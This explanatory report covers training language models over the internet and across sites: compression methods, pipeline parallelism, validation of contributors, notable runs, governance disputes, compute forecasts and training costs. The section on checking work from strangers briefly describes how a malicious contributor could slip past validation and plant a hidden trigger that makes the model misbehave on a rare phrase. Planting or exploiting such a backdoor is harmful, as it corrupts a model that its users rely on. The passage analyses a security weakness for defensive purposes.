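The savings follow from Lidin and colleagues' settings. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each. For each one, it needs 12 bits to give the position, because 2^12 = 4,096, and 2 bits for the value. Two bits can distinguish only four values, so the program sorts the changes into four bins and sends the bin number. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) explains that each bin stands for the average of the values in it. One block then takes:

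64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. Positions make up six-sevenths of the compressed message. A more compact code could describe each one in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it slowed things down too much.

Compression reduces the data for the whole model from about 290 gigabytes to 2, which participants send only once every 30 steps. The table applies each method's published settings to a model of this size.

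| Method | Size of a full update | Steps between updates | Average upload per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 32-bit | 288 GB | 1 | 288 GB |
| DiLoCo | 288 GB | 500 | 0.58 GB |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 4-bit | 36 GB, in fragments | 100 | 0.36 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 2 GB | 30 | 0.07 GB |

These figures cover uploads, which are usually slower than downloads on a home connection. SparseLoCo reduces downloads less, because each participant fetches everyone else's updates and averages them itself. With 20 participants, each one downloads about 37 gigabytes per round, and the amount grows with every participant who joins.

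Lidin and colleagues report that communication averaged 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, assuming limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. This looks too fast, because at those speeds the upload would take over two minutes and the downloads about ten. The figures would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips separately.

With these settings, uploading the updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over a 60-megabit connection would take about seven months instead of thousands of years. A home user's main obstacle would then be memory rather than the connection.

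### Splitting the model between participants

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require each participant to hold the whole model. Training usually stores each parameter and two running averages that the optimiser uses. At 4 bytes per number, a model with 72 billion parameters needs 864 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24. DiLoCo stores two more numbers per parameter for the outer step, which adds two-thirds to the total, although Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in a computer's ordinary memory until it is needed. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

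Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each participant only some of the model's layers. The participant with the first layers processes a piece of text and sends the results, called activations, to the participant with the next layers. The participant with the last layers compares the prediction with the actual text, and corrections travel back through the layers. Each participant adjusts only its own layers.

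Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralised training, built its Agora system in this way and used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, with several participants holding copies of each. Coordinating programs send each piece of text through one participant per stage. They send more text to faster participants and skip any that stop responding.

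The difficulty is that participants have to exchange activations constantly, not once every few hundred steps. In this model, each token has 5,120 activation values, and each piece of text has 4,096 tokens:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

On a connection of 200 megabits a second, that takes over three seconds between each pair of stages, and as long again on the way back. Agora reduces the amount about a hundredfold by restricting what the layers can produce. The matrices that write each layer's output have the form:

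W = ZUᵀ

All participants share U, a matrix with 5,120 rows and about 51 columns, and training adjusts only Z. Every output is therefore a combination of U's columns. A participant can subtract some parts that the receiver already has and send about 51 numbers per token, from which the receiver can reconstruct all 5,120 values exactly.

No information is lost in transmission, but the model has fewer adjustable parameters. Avraham and colleagues found that this did no harm in tests on models with about 1 billion parameters, but it is uncertain whether that holds for much larger models.

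Participants with copies of the same stage also have to keep those copies similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their parameters in the background, a different 5% each time, so they cover the whole stage every 400 steps. Each participant adds the resulting correction to its current parameters instead of overwriting them, which preserves the updates it made during the averaging.

Pipeline parallelism needs less bandwidth relative to computation as a model's layers get wider. Doubling their width doubles the number of activations to send but roughly quadruples the computation in each stage, so participants have more time to send each megabit while their chips are busy. Larger models may need more stages, however, and each extra stage adds another trip across the internet.

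Splitting the model could also affect who controls it. Avraham and colleagues present Agora as a way for contributors to own a model collectively, because no contributor has all of it and so none can leave with a complete copy. In their run, though, Pluralis operated machines in every stage and stored regular checkpoints of the model, so the company had all of it even if no outside contributor did.

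### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at a task only requires running the model, not calculating gradients. Participants can download the current parameters, generate attempts and send the text to a central group of computers that does the training.

The text of a 10,000-token attempt takes up tens of kilobytes, while a 32-bit gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 128 gigabytes. Participants still have to download the new parameters, but they don't have to send any back. At 16 bits each, the parameters come to 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second.

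In asynchronous reinforcement learning, participants keep generating attempts while they wait for this download, using an older version of the model that is often two to five updates behind, as Epoch AI explains. The central computers then run the attempts through the latest version before calculating the update. This repeats some work, but slow connections cause much less idle time.

Generating attempts also takes most of the chips' time. Calculating gradients takes about twice as many operations, but generation is slower because it is limited by how quickly a chip can read from its memory. For INTELLECT-2, a model that Prime Intellect trained in this way, the participants generating attempts used four times as much compute as the computers doing the training. Prime Intellect increased generation's share by discarding any group of attempts that provided no training signal, such as one in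 which every attempt got the same score.

Participants need less memory than in pre-training, because they don't store the optimiser's running averages. Even so, 64 gigabytes is more than a gaming card holds. Prime Intellect has also split models into stages for this kind of work, in a project to generate synthetic data.

But reinforcement learning can't replace pre-training. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model, so the volunteers' computers contributed only to the last part of its training. The method is most useful to people who already have a capable open-weight model to improve.

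### How much quality is lost with more copies?

When several copies of a model train separately, each trains on less text between exchanges, and their weights diverge. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of different sizes with one, two, four or eight copies, keeping the total amount of text the same. The table compares each model's loss with the loss from ordinary data parallelism.

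| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo does slightly better than ordinary training when it trains a single copy of the model, because its outer step helps even when there is nothing to average. Adding more copies makes the result worse, but less so for larger models.

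These small percentages matter because reducing loss takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates from the results that going from one copy to eight reduces effective compute by a factor of 1.5. Interpolating between Charles and colleagues' model sizes gives a factor of about 1.9 at 90 million parameters and 1.4 at 2.4 billion, so Epoch AI's figure is reasonable, though it may be too pessimistic for large models.

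It's much harder to know what would happen with thousands of copies. Epoch AI extrapolates the trend to 10,000 copies and gets a sixfold loss, assuming that every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the loss by 1.5, but Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight. The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64 workers and gave each one the same amount of training, so going from 8 workers to 64 took eight times as much compute. This reduced perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was small, but the result suggests that adding copies eventually helps very little.

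A project with thousands of participants could limit the number of copies of the model by having many people share each one, as Agora does, but it would then have to handle the constant traffic of pipeline parallelism.

### Machines that differ, fail or disappear

Computers in a decentralised run usually differ, and slow ones hold up fast ones. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that combining gradients from chips with different number formats can also introduce errors that nobody notices. Universities and companies often use firewalls that block incoming connections, so participants often can't contact each other directly. Luo and colleagues solve this with a central cloud server to which each participant opens its own connection. They tested it by training models of up to about 1 billion parameters across several universities. Covenant-72B's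 participants avoided the same problem by uploading their updates to cloud storage for others to download.

People also join and leave during training. A newcomer to Agora first downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date by the time the download finishes. Taking part in averaging immediately would set back the others' progress, so the newcomer spends 400 steps receiving updates without contributing, and another 100 processing text to warm up its optimiser. Participants who miss two out of three rounds of averaging have to leave and rejoin.

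In Avraham and colleagues' smaller tests, training worked even when some machines were ten times as fast as others, and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of participants completed each round of averaging. But they still required connections of at least 200 megabits a second, over three times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's calculation.

### Checking work from strangers

A company that runs its own data centres can generally trust its computers. In a training run that anyone can join, a participant might send random numbers, copy somebody else's update to collect a reward, or try to damage the model. Checking everyone's work by repeating it would defeat the purpose of sharing it out.

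Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which rewards participants for useful contributions. A validator tests the model on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update, and scores the update by how much the loss falls. Because this takes time, the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking of them all. It also runs quicker checks on every participant, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

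To detect copying, Gauntlet gives each participant particular text to train on. An update from a participant who trained on that text should improve the model at least as much on it as on other text. If the update helps more with randomly chosen text, the participant probably didn't do the assigned work and gets a negative score. The system also scales each update relative to the typical size, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

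Checking of this kind leaves some work unused. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round of the Covenant-72B run and the validator selected 17, so almost a third of the submissions went unused. Some of the extra participants were deliberate spares, because Lidin and colleagues wanted replacements ready when people dropped out.

Gauntlet is better suited to catching laziness than sabotage. It tests whether an update improves predictions on a small sample of ordinary text. In principle, a malicious participant could send an update that passes this test but also teaches the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears, because the sample is unlikely to include that phrase.

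Agora mainly checks participants before they join. A central service tests their hardware and connection, verifies that they are running unmodified software, and issues a signed credential that other participants can check for themselves. If a participant misbehaves, the service can exclude them by refusing to renew their credential. Pluralis runs this service, so strangers can contribute to training only if the company lets them in.

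## What has training over the internet produced, and how far can it grow?

The largest pre-training run over the internet, measured by training compute, produced Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI described in March 2026. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the estimated compute for Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of that for Grok 4. The model is roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

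The table lists the main runs, with LLaMA-2-70B for comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25. The compute figures are estimates (6 × parameters × tokens), except the one for Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis measured.

| Model | Reported | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
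| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | – |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B (one data centre) | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

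Parameter counts are a poor guide here. *Orion-100B* describes its model as the largest anyone has pre-trained over the open internet, but it is the largest only by parameter count. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, when the model had trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. At the run's average speed, training on as much text as Covenant-72B would have taken almost five years. Cruz presents Orion as a test of the system, and the test went well, since 48 separate chips in five American data centres trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one place, but it didn't produce a usable model.

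### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first 10-billion-parameter model trained by a group of contributors around the world. Up to 14 contributors took part at once, each with eight H100 chips, and all needed the organisers' approval. Distance slowed training modestly. According to Prime Intellect, the chips spent 96% of their time computing when every site was in the United States and 83% when the sites were spread across the world. A typical exchange of updates took 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds worldwide.

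INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because its training run was small, and training over the internet seems to have made it only modestly worse. It scored only a little better than guessing on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, trained with about 1.4 times the compute, scored 41.7 and beat it on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. Epoch AI's capability index puts INTELLECT-1 at about 98, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from about the same time with similar training compute, is level with INTELLECT-1 on the index.

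Nous Research's Consilience was trained with almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from its first run, while the project was still under way. Nous had also trained it partly on code and multilingual text, which does little to raise scores on English-language tests. Even so, a score at the level of guessing is poor after 1.2 trillion tokens, and more compute doesn't guarantee a better model when training recipes differ this much.

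Covenant AI started its run on 12 September 2025, after practising on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from the project, gave a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, but the run ended with about 1.1 trillion. Fewer people took part than the schedule assumed, so partway through Lidin and colleagues held the size of the training steps constant for a while to give the model more time to process its training text.

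On MMLU, Covenant-72B narrowly beat both LLaMA-2-70B and K2 Diamond, an open 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary cluster. But Covenant-72B lost to LLaMA-2-70B on five of the other six tests, sometimes by 4 or 5 points. After further training for conversation, it followed instructions much better than the chat versions of the other two models, but it solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2's chat model.

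Covenant-72B reached this level with 57% of LLaMA-2-70B's compute, but it also had the benefit of at least two more years of research. At the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured, two years of progress would cut the compute needed to about 41%. Covenant AI also finished training on 14 billion tokens of carefully chosen text, about a quarter of it instructions and answers, which improved results on the harder tests. The comparison is rough, because Patel and Han worked with tiny models and Meta never published its data, but it suggests that a developer with a data centre could have made an equally good model in 2025 with less compute, though perhaps not far less.

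Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is fairly dismissive of the result, writing in *ImportAI 449* that this kind of training can build "some non-trivial models that have vague utility". He thinks such models might one day run on people's own devices while proprietary ones dominate the cloud. Clark has an obvious interest in the matter, but the scores support his view. Covenant-72B is too weak to count as a sub-frontier model, and even the K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model was trained with about twice as much compute.

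Pluralis-8B used half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but was trained under harder conditions. Its machines were smaller, each held only part of the model, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The model's predictions got worse, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Per unit of available computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a standard program training a similar model on H100s in a data centre.

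Avraham and colleagues judge Pluralis-8B by its training loss, which stayed close to, but slightly worse than, that of a reference run in a single cluster. The reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B trained for about 60,000. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't test whether compression did any harm. Pluralis set the training schedule for 154,900 steps, about 1.3 trillion tokens, and ended the run at 39% of that. The learning rate (the size of each update to the model) was therefore still well above its planned final value, which usually leaves a model worse than it could be.

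### Post-training over the internet

Small projects have got more useful models from post-training. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 nodes generate attempts at tasks. Epoch AI called this the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025.

Nous Research ran a more informative experiment, described in *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. The company post-trained a 36-billion-parameter model twice on the same recipe, once in an ordinary cluster and once across 24 nodes in data centres connected by the internet. The nodes exchanged updates while they were computing, so they lost practically no time. The internet version did better on a set of tests, but this could be due to luck, since there was only one pair of runs, or to the runs' different optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into changes to the model. The result suggests that distance doesn't have to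 make a model worse in post-training at this scale, but it doesn't show that distance improves one.

Like INTELLECT-2, Hermes 4.3 gets most of its ability from a base model trained in another developer's data centre. Nous Research built it on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Prime Intellect did the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. Epoch AI takes the success of that run as a sign that larger decentralised runs will follow. The run can equally be taken as a sign that a developer experienced in decentralised training will train centrally when it can get enough chips in one place.

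### Who could take part?

Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join Covenant-72B without asking permission. Cruz puts the rent for these at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but the system accepted updates from at most 20 at a time, and from 17 on average.

Cruz argues that this is open participation in name only, and offers his own system as the alternative because a participant needs just one older chip, at $1.25 an hour. But Macrocosmos itself rented all the chips for the Orion run, and plans to admit strangers later. The low entry price also doesn't make the training cheap. Orion's 48 chips together cost $60 an hour and performed about 4.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second, after allowing for pauses. By the same calculation, one Covenant participant performed about 4 × 10^15 a second for $50 an hour, so Orion cost slightly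 more per operation.

Pluralis-8B is a better test of whether ordinary people can contribute, because Pluralis excluded nearly all data-centre chips. More than half of the 330 contributing machines had one of Nvidia's two top gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. Each machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of memory on its graphics card, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a fast, responsive connection. The typical machine greatly exceeded these requirements, with 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 703 megabits a second. Few home computers match that, so many of these machines were probably rented servers or professional workstations.

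The system also depended heavily on Pluralis. The company ran the first and last of the model's seven stages entirely on 24 of its own machines and placed four more in each of the other five stages. In total, it supplied 44 machines, compared with about 60 from contributors at any moment. The first and last stages accounted for 12 of the model's 32 layers and about 30% of the available computing power.

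Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them, usually after a wait of several hours. It turned most requests away because it had capped the number of contributors at 60. More copies of a stage would have raised the risk of the copies drifting apart, so Pluralis didn't add machines even to the stage that was slowing down all the others. Even if Pluralis had admitted everyone at once, its contributors would have supplied about ten times as much computing power as they did, and the system would still have been a little slower than Covenant's.

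### Who controlled the network?

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for computing work. The network consists of "subnets", each with its own task and team, and distributes new tokens, called emissions, among them. On 9 April 2026, a month after presenting the model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor.

Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's central promise, that nobody controls it, was a lie. Three people jointly approve changes to the network, but Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controls this group and makes changes whenever he likes. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Dare accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own discussion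 channels, retiring its infrastructure without consent, and selling tokens at times chosen to pressure the company.

Steeves denied this the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets, amounting to under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, because the subnets weren't running, and that anyone's sale reduces a subnet's emissions. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He didn't reply to the broader charge that he controls how the network changes.

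Both accounts say that Steeves sold tokens and overrode Dare's control of a channel. Even if Steeves had no special privileges, one large investor's sales could cut the income of the people supplying the chips. The price of Bittensor's main token fell 15%, from $338 to $285, within two hours of the announcement. The computers had many owners, but this evidently did little to spread control over the project.

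The subnet continued under the name Teutonic, with Steeves as first author of its technical report, and replaced pooled training with a contest. Anyone could download the current best model, train it further however they liked, and submit the result as a challenger. An evaluation program tested both models on the same text, and the challenger replaced the current model if its predictions were better by a clear margin. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 of these comparisons in 70 days, of which challengers won 203.

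The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3 on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. This result may be less impressive than it looks, because nobody has published how much compute the contestants used or what they trained on, or checked whether their data included test questions. The rules also did not forbid training on text written by much stronger models. The method wastes a lot of work, since about nine in ten challengers lost. Each contestant also has to be able to train the whole model alone, which is manageable with 8.6 billion parameters but would be far harder with the trillion that TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* gives as the project's eventual goal.

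### Can it catch up with the frontier?

Epoch AI considered this in December 2025. The largest decentralised pre-training runs had then used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Since 2020, however, such runs had grown by a factor of 600,000, or about 20 times a year, while the largest runs at the frontier grew about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

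years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

Epoch AI's figure of five and a half years fits the more precise gap of about 1,700 between Consilience and Grok 4. A gap of exactly 1,000 would give five years.

Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, and uses two earlier projects to estimate a ceiling. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as was used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. That much money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

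Both ceilings are far below the projected frontier. After five and a half years of fivefold annual growth, the frontier would be at 5 × 10^26 × 5^5.5, or about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP. That is more than a thousand times the compute that Bitcoin's money would buy today. Even if chips improved 1.4-fold a year, the network would fall short by a factor of about 180. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training won't catch up this decade, and its figures justify a stronger statement. It also expects rapid growth to last another three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, decentralised training would reach even the Bitcoin ceiling in less than three.

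The ceilings are probably too high as well. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate pieces of a simulation without exchanging much data, and many of their computers would have been too weak for a run like Pluralis-8B. Bitcoin's machines can do almost nothing except mine Bitcoin, so the comparison holds only if people spend another $30 billion on different equipment in the hope of a reward as attractive as Bitcoin's.

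Epoch AI also seems to have overestimated the network that trained Covenant-72B. It gives a speed of 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But Lidin and colleagues' settings imply that each participant processed 11.8 million tokens in a round of about 21 minutes. With 17 participants, that comes to roughly 157,000 tokens a second:

157,000 × 6 × 72 billion ≈ 7 × 10^16 operations a second

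At that speed, the network was over 4,000 times slower than the data centre. The lower figure is also more consistent with Epoch AI's statement that existing networks could grow at least 30-fold before reaching the scale of Folding@home.

The runs of 2026 didn't keep up with the forecast. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the largest run grew eightfold in 15 months, or 5.3 times a year. The frontier is growing almost as fast, and at those rates closing a thousandfold gap would take more than a century. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B came later and were much smaller runs. Two record runs are too few to establish a trend, and one well-funded project could raise the growth rate, but so far there is little sign of growth at 20 times a year.

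The main shortage is of chips. Epoch AI calculated that INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times larger if participants had sent a quarter as many numbers, each half as long. Developers normally increase training text in proportion to model size, so a model eight times larger needs 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute. Covenant AI used even stronger compression to train a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, but on only 10% more text, so its compute grew by a factor of 8 instead of 50 or more. The connections could handle the larger model, but the 17 participants couldn't supply enough compute to train it fully.

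In principle, enough chips exist for training over the internet to grow. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centre held less than 2% of that stock, and many of the chips are idle some of the time. But a company with spare chips can usually rent them out for ordinary money, particularly when rents are rising, as they did in 2026, so a decentralised project has to offer something better.

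### Large companies can join their own sites

Training a model across several sites is much easier for companies with many data centres, because they own all the machines and can lay their own cables. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to connect its largest AI sites in different regions so that it can train models across them.

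Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates how far decentralized training could grow. Hardly anywhere in the United States could supply ten gigawatts to a single site, so the study considers building data centres beside 23 gas power stations in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together, the data centres could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

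The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange gradients after every training step, as in ordinary data parallelism. To finish in 100 days, each step can take only about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a further quarter of a second for the exchange, so that the run takes at most 5% longer than it would in one place. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of cable. Sending the gradients at 16 bits per number over a link of 6 petabits a second adds:

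72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6,000 trillion bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The exchange therefore just fits. Each link would be over 50 million times as fast as the upload speed Lidin and colleagues assumed for a Covenant-72B participant.

Such a network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for the cable and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion that Epoch AI expects the buildings to cost, not counting chips. This is a worst-case estimate, since methods like DiLoCo would need far less capacity.

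Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can find enough power for it. Long cables between sites can fail, and each site has its own permits, builders and regulators. A single campus is also safer if methods change, because it can run techniques designed for distant sites as well as those that only work on one campus. But electricity companies prefer several moderate customers to one enormous one, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a training run across sites once it needs more than about ten gigawatts.

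Whether multi-site training widens the gap depends on what would otherwise limit the leaders. If a company could get only one gigawatt at each site, joining ten sites would give it ten times the compute, equal to about 17 months of growth at the frontier's recent rate. Multi-site training would then remove a limit that would have given everyone else time to catch up. If companies can keep finding enough power for a single campus, it makes much less difference.

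Developers in the middle, such as a company or group of universities with several modest clusters, could also use DiLoCo to train a model too large for any one cluster, without a $410 million network. They might well produce better sub-frontier models than volunteers do, because a few clusters are easier to coordinate and their operators don't have to check one another's work. But they wouldn't get much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run would use about 100,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and 17 times as much as a decentralised network the size of Bitcoin.

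## Who trains capable models from scratch, and what does it cost?

At least 21 organisations have trained a model from scratch, rather than starting from one somebody else had released, using more than 10^24 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. They include AI companies, universities, a telephone company and a chip maker. The final training run for such a model can cost as little as a few million dollars, but developing the model costs considerably more.

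### Who the developers are

Chinese companies train many of the best sub-frontier models. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts the figure at 33 trillion, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, lists 40 billion active parameters for Z.ai's GLM-5.1, 32 billion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 17 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. To reach 10^25 FLOP, their developers would have needed 42, 52 and 98 trillion tokens respectively, so at least Kimi and Qwen probably used less.

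Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives Kimi K3's total size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but not its training compute. It reports that the model's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is the company's own figure, but it matches Tadepalli's estimate for the whole field.

Smaller Western companies train at a similar scale. Arcee AI had 30 staff and had raised just under $50 million when it trained Trinity Large, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking*. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used about eight times as much compute for Inkling as Arcee used for Trinity Large. The company acknowledges that Inkling isn't the strongest model available, and sells a service for customising it. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral, a French company, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large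 2 in 2024, more than either Arcee or Thinking Machines used.

Nvidia gives away Nemotron 3 Ultra along with training data and instructions. It has a commercial reason to do so, since most people who train or run models need its chips.

Several governments and universities want their own models. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 for a South Korean government project, partly to reduce the country's reliance on foreign systems (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained Apertus on a national supercomputer in 2025. The K2-Horizon models also came from a university. A Japanese project trained the two models described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, trains the Olmo models.

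Individuals can train small models. AI Beat reports that the researchers Alec Radford, Nick Levine and David Duvenaud released Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training took about 14,000 chip-hours. At Lambda's 2026 price of $3.99 an hour, the training would cost about $56,000. Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, so he is not a typical hobbyist, but a modest research grant could cover the cost.

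The table ranks these and a few other models by pre-training compute, estimated with the same rule as before. A dash means the developer's public material discussed here gives no figure.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 975 billion (41 billion) | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | – |
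| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | – |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | September 2025 | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4,096 GH200 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | K2 Team | November 2026 | 32 billion (all) | 22 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | H200 |
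| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | K2 Team | November 2026 | 375 billion (24 billion) | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | H200 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 688 billion (33 billion) | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 512 B200 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | January 2026 | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 B300 |
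| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | November 2025 | 32 billion (all) | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,024 H100 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | LLM-jp | October 2026 | 8.6 billion (all) | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | – |
| Mula-7B-A1B | Intel | April 2026 | 7 billion (1 billion) | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 3,072 Intel GPU tiles |
| Talkie | Radford, Levine and Duvenaud | 2026 | 13 billion (all) | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | – |

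Even models trained from scratch can depend on other developers' models. Thinking Machines used text generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

### What does a final run cost?

The best-known training cost is DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3. The company calculated it in a December 2024 technical report by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, so it is not an estimate of the full cost of developing V3.

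Final runs at this scale still cost a similar amount. SK Telecom planned for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. That would cost $5.4 million at Cruz's price of about $50 an hour for eight B200s. Arcee used 2,048 of the newer B300s for 33 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $10 million at the same rate. B300s normally cost more, but large customers often pay less than list prices.

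Training compute is only a rough guide to cost. Arcee's run used nearly twice as many chip-hours as SK Telecom planned for, but about a fifth less training compute, as estimated by the rule. One likely reason is that Trinity Large uses a very small share of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy.

People easily confuse the cost of a training run with the cost of a whole project, as happened with Trinity Large. VentureBeat says Arcee committed $20 million to a single training run. But Arcee, quoted in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, says the $20 million covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. If the largest model's final run cost about $10 million, it took roughly half the budget, a high share because a 30-person company with little money can't afford much research.

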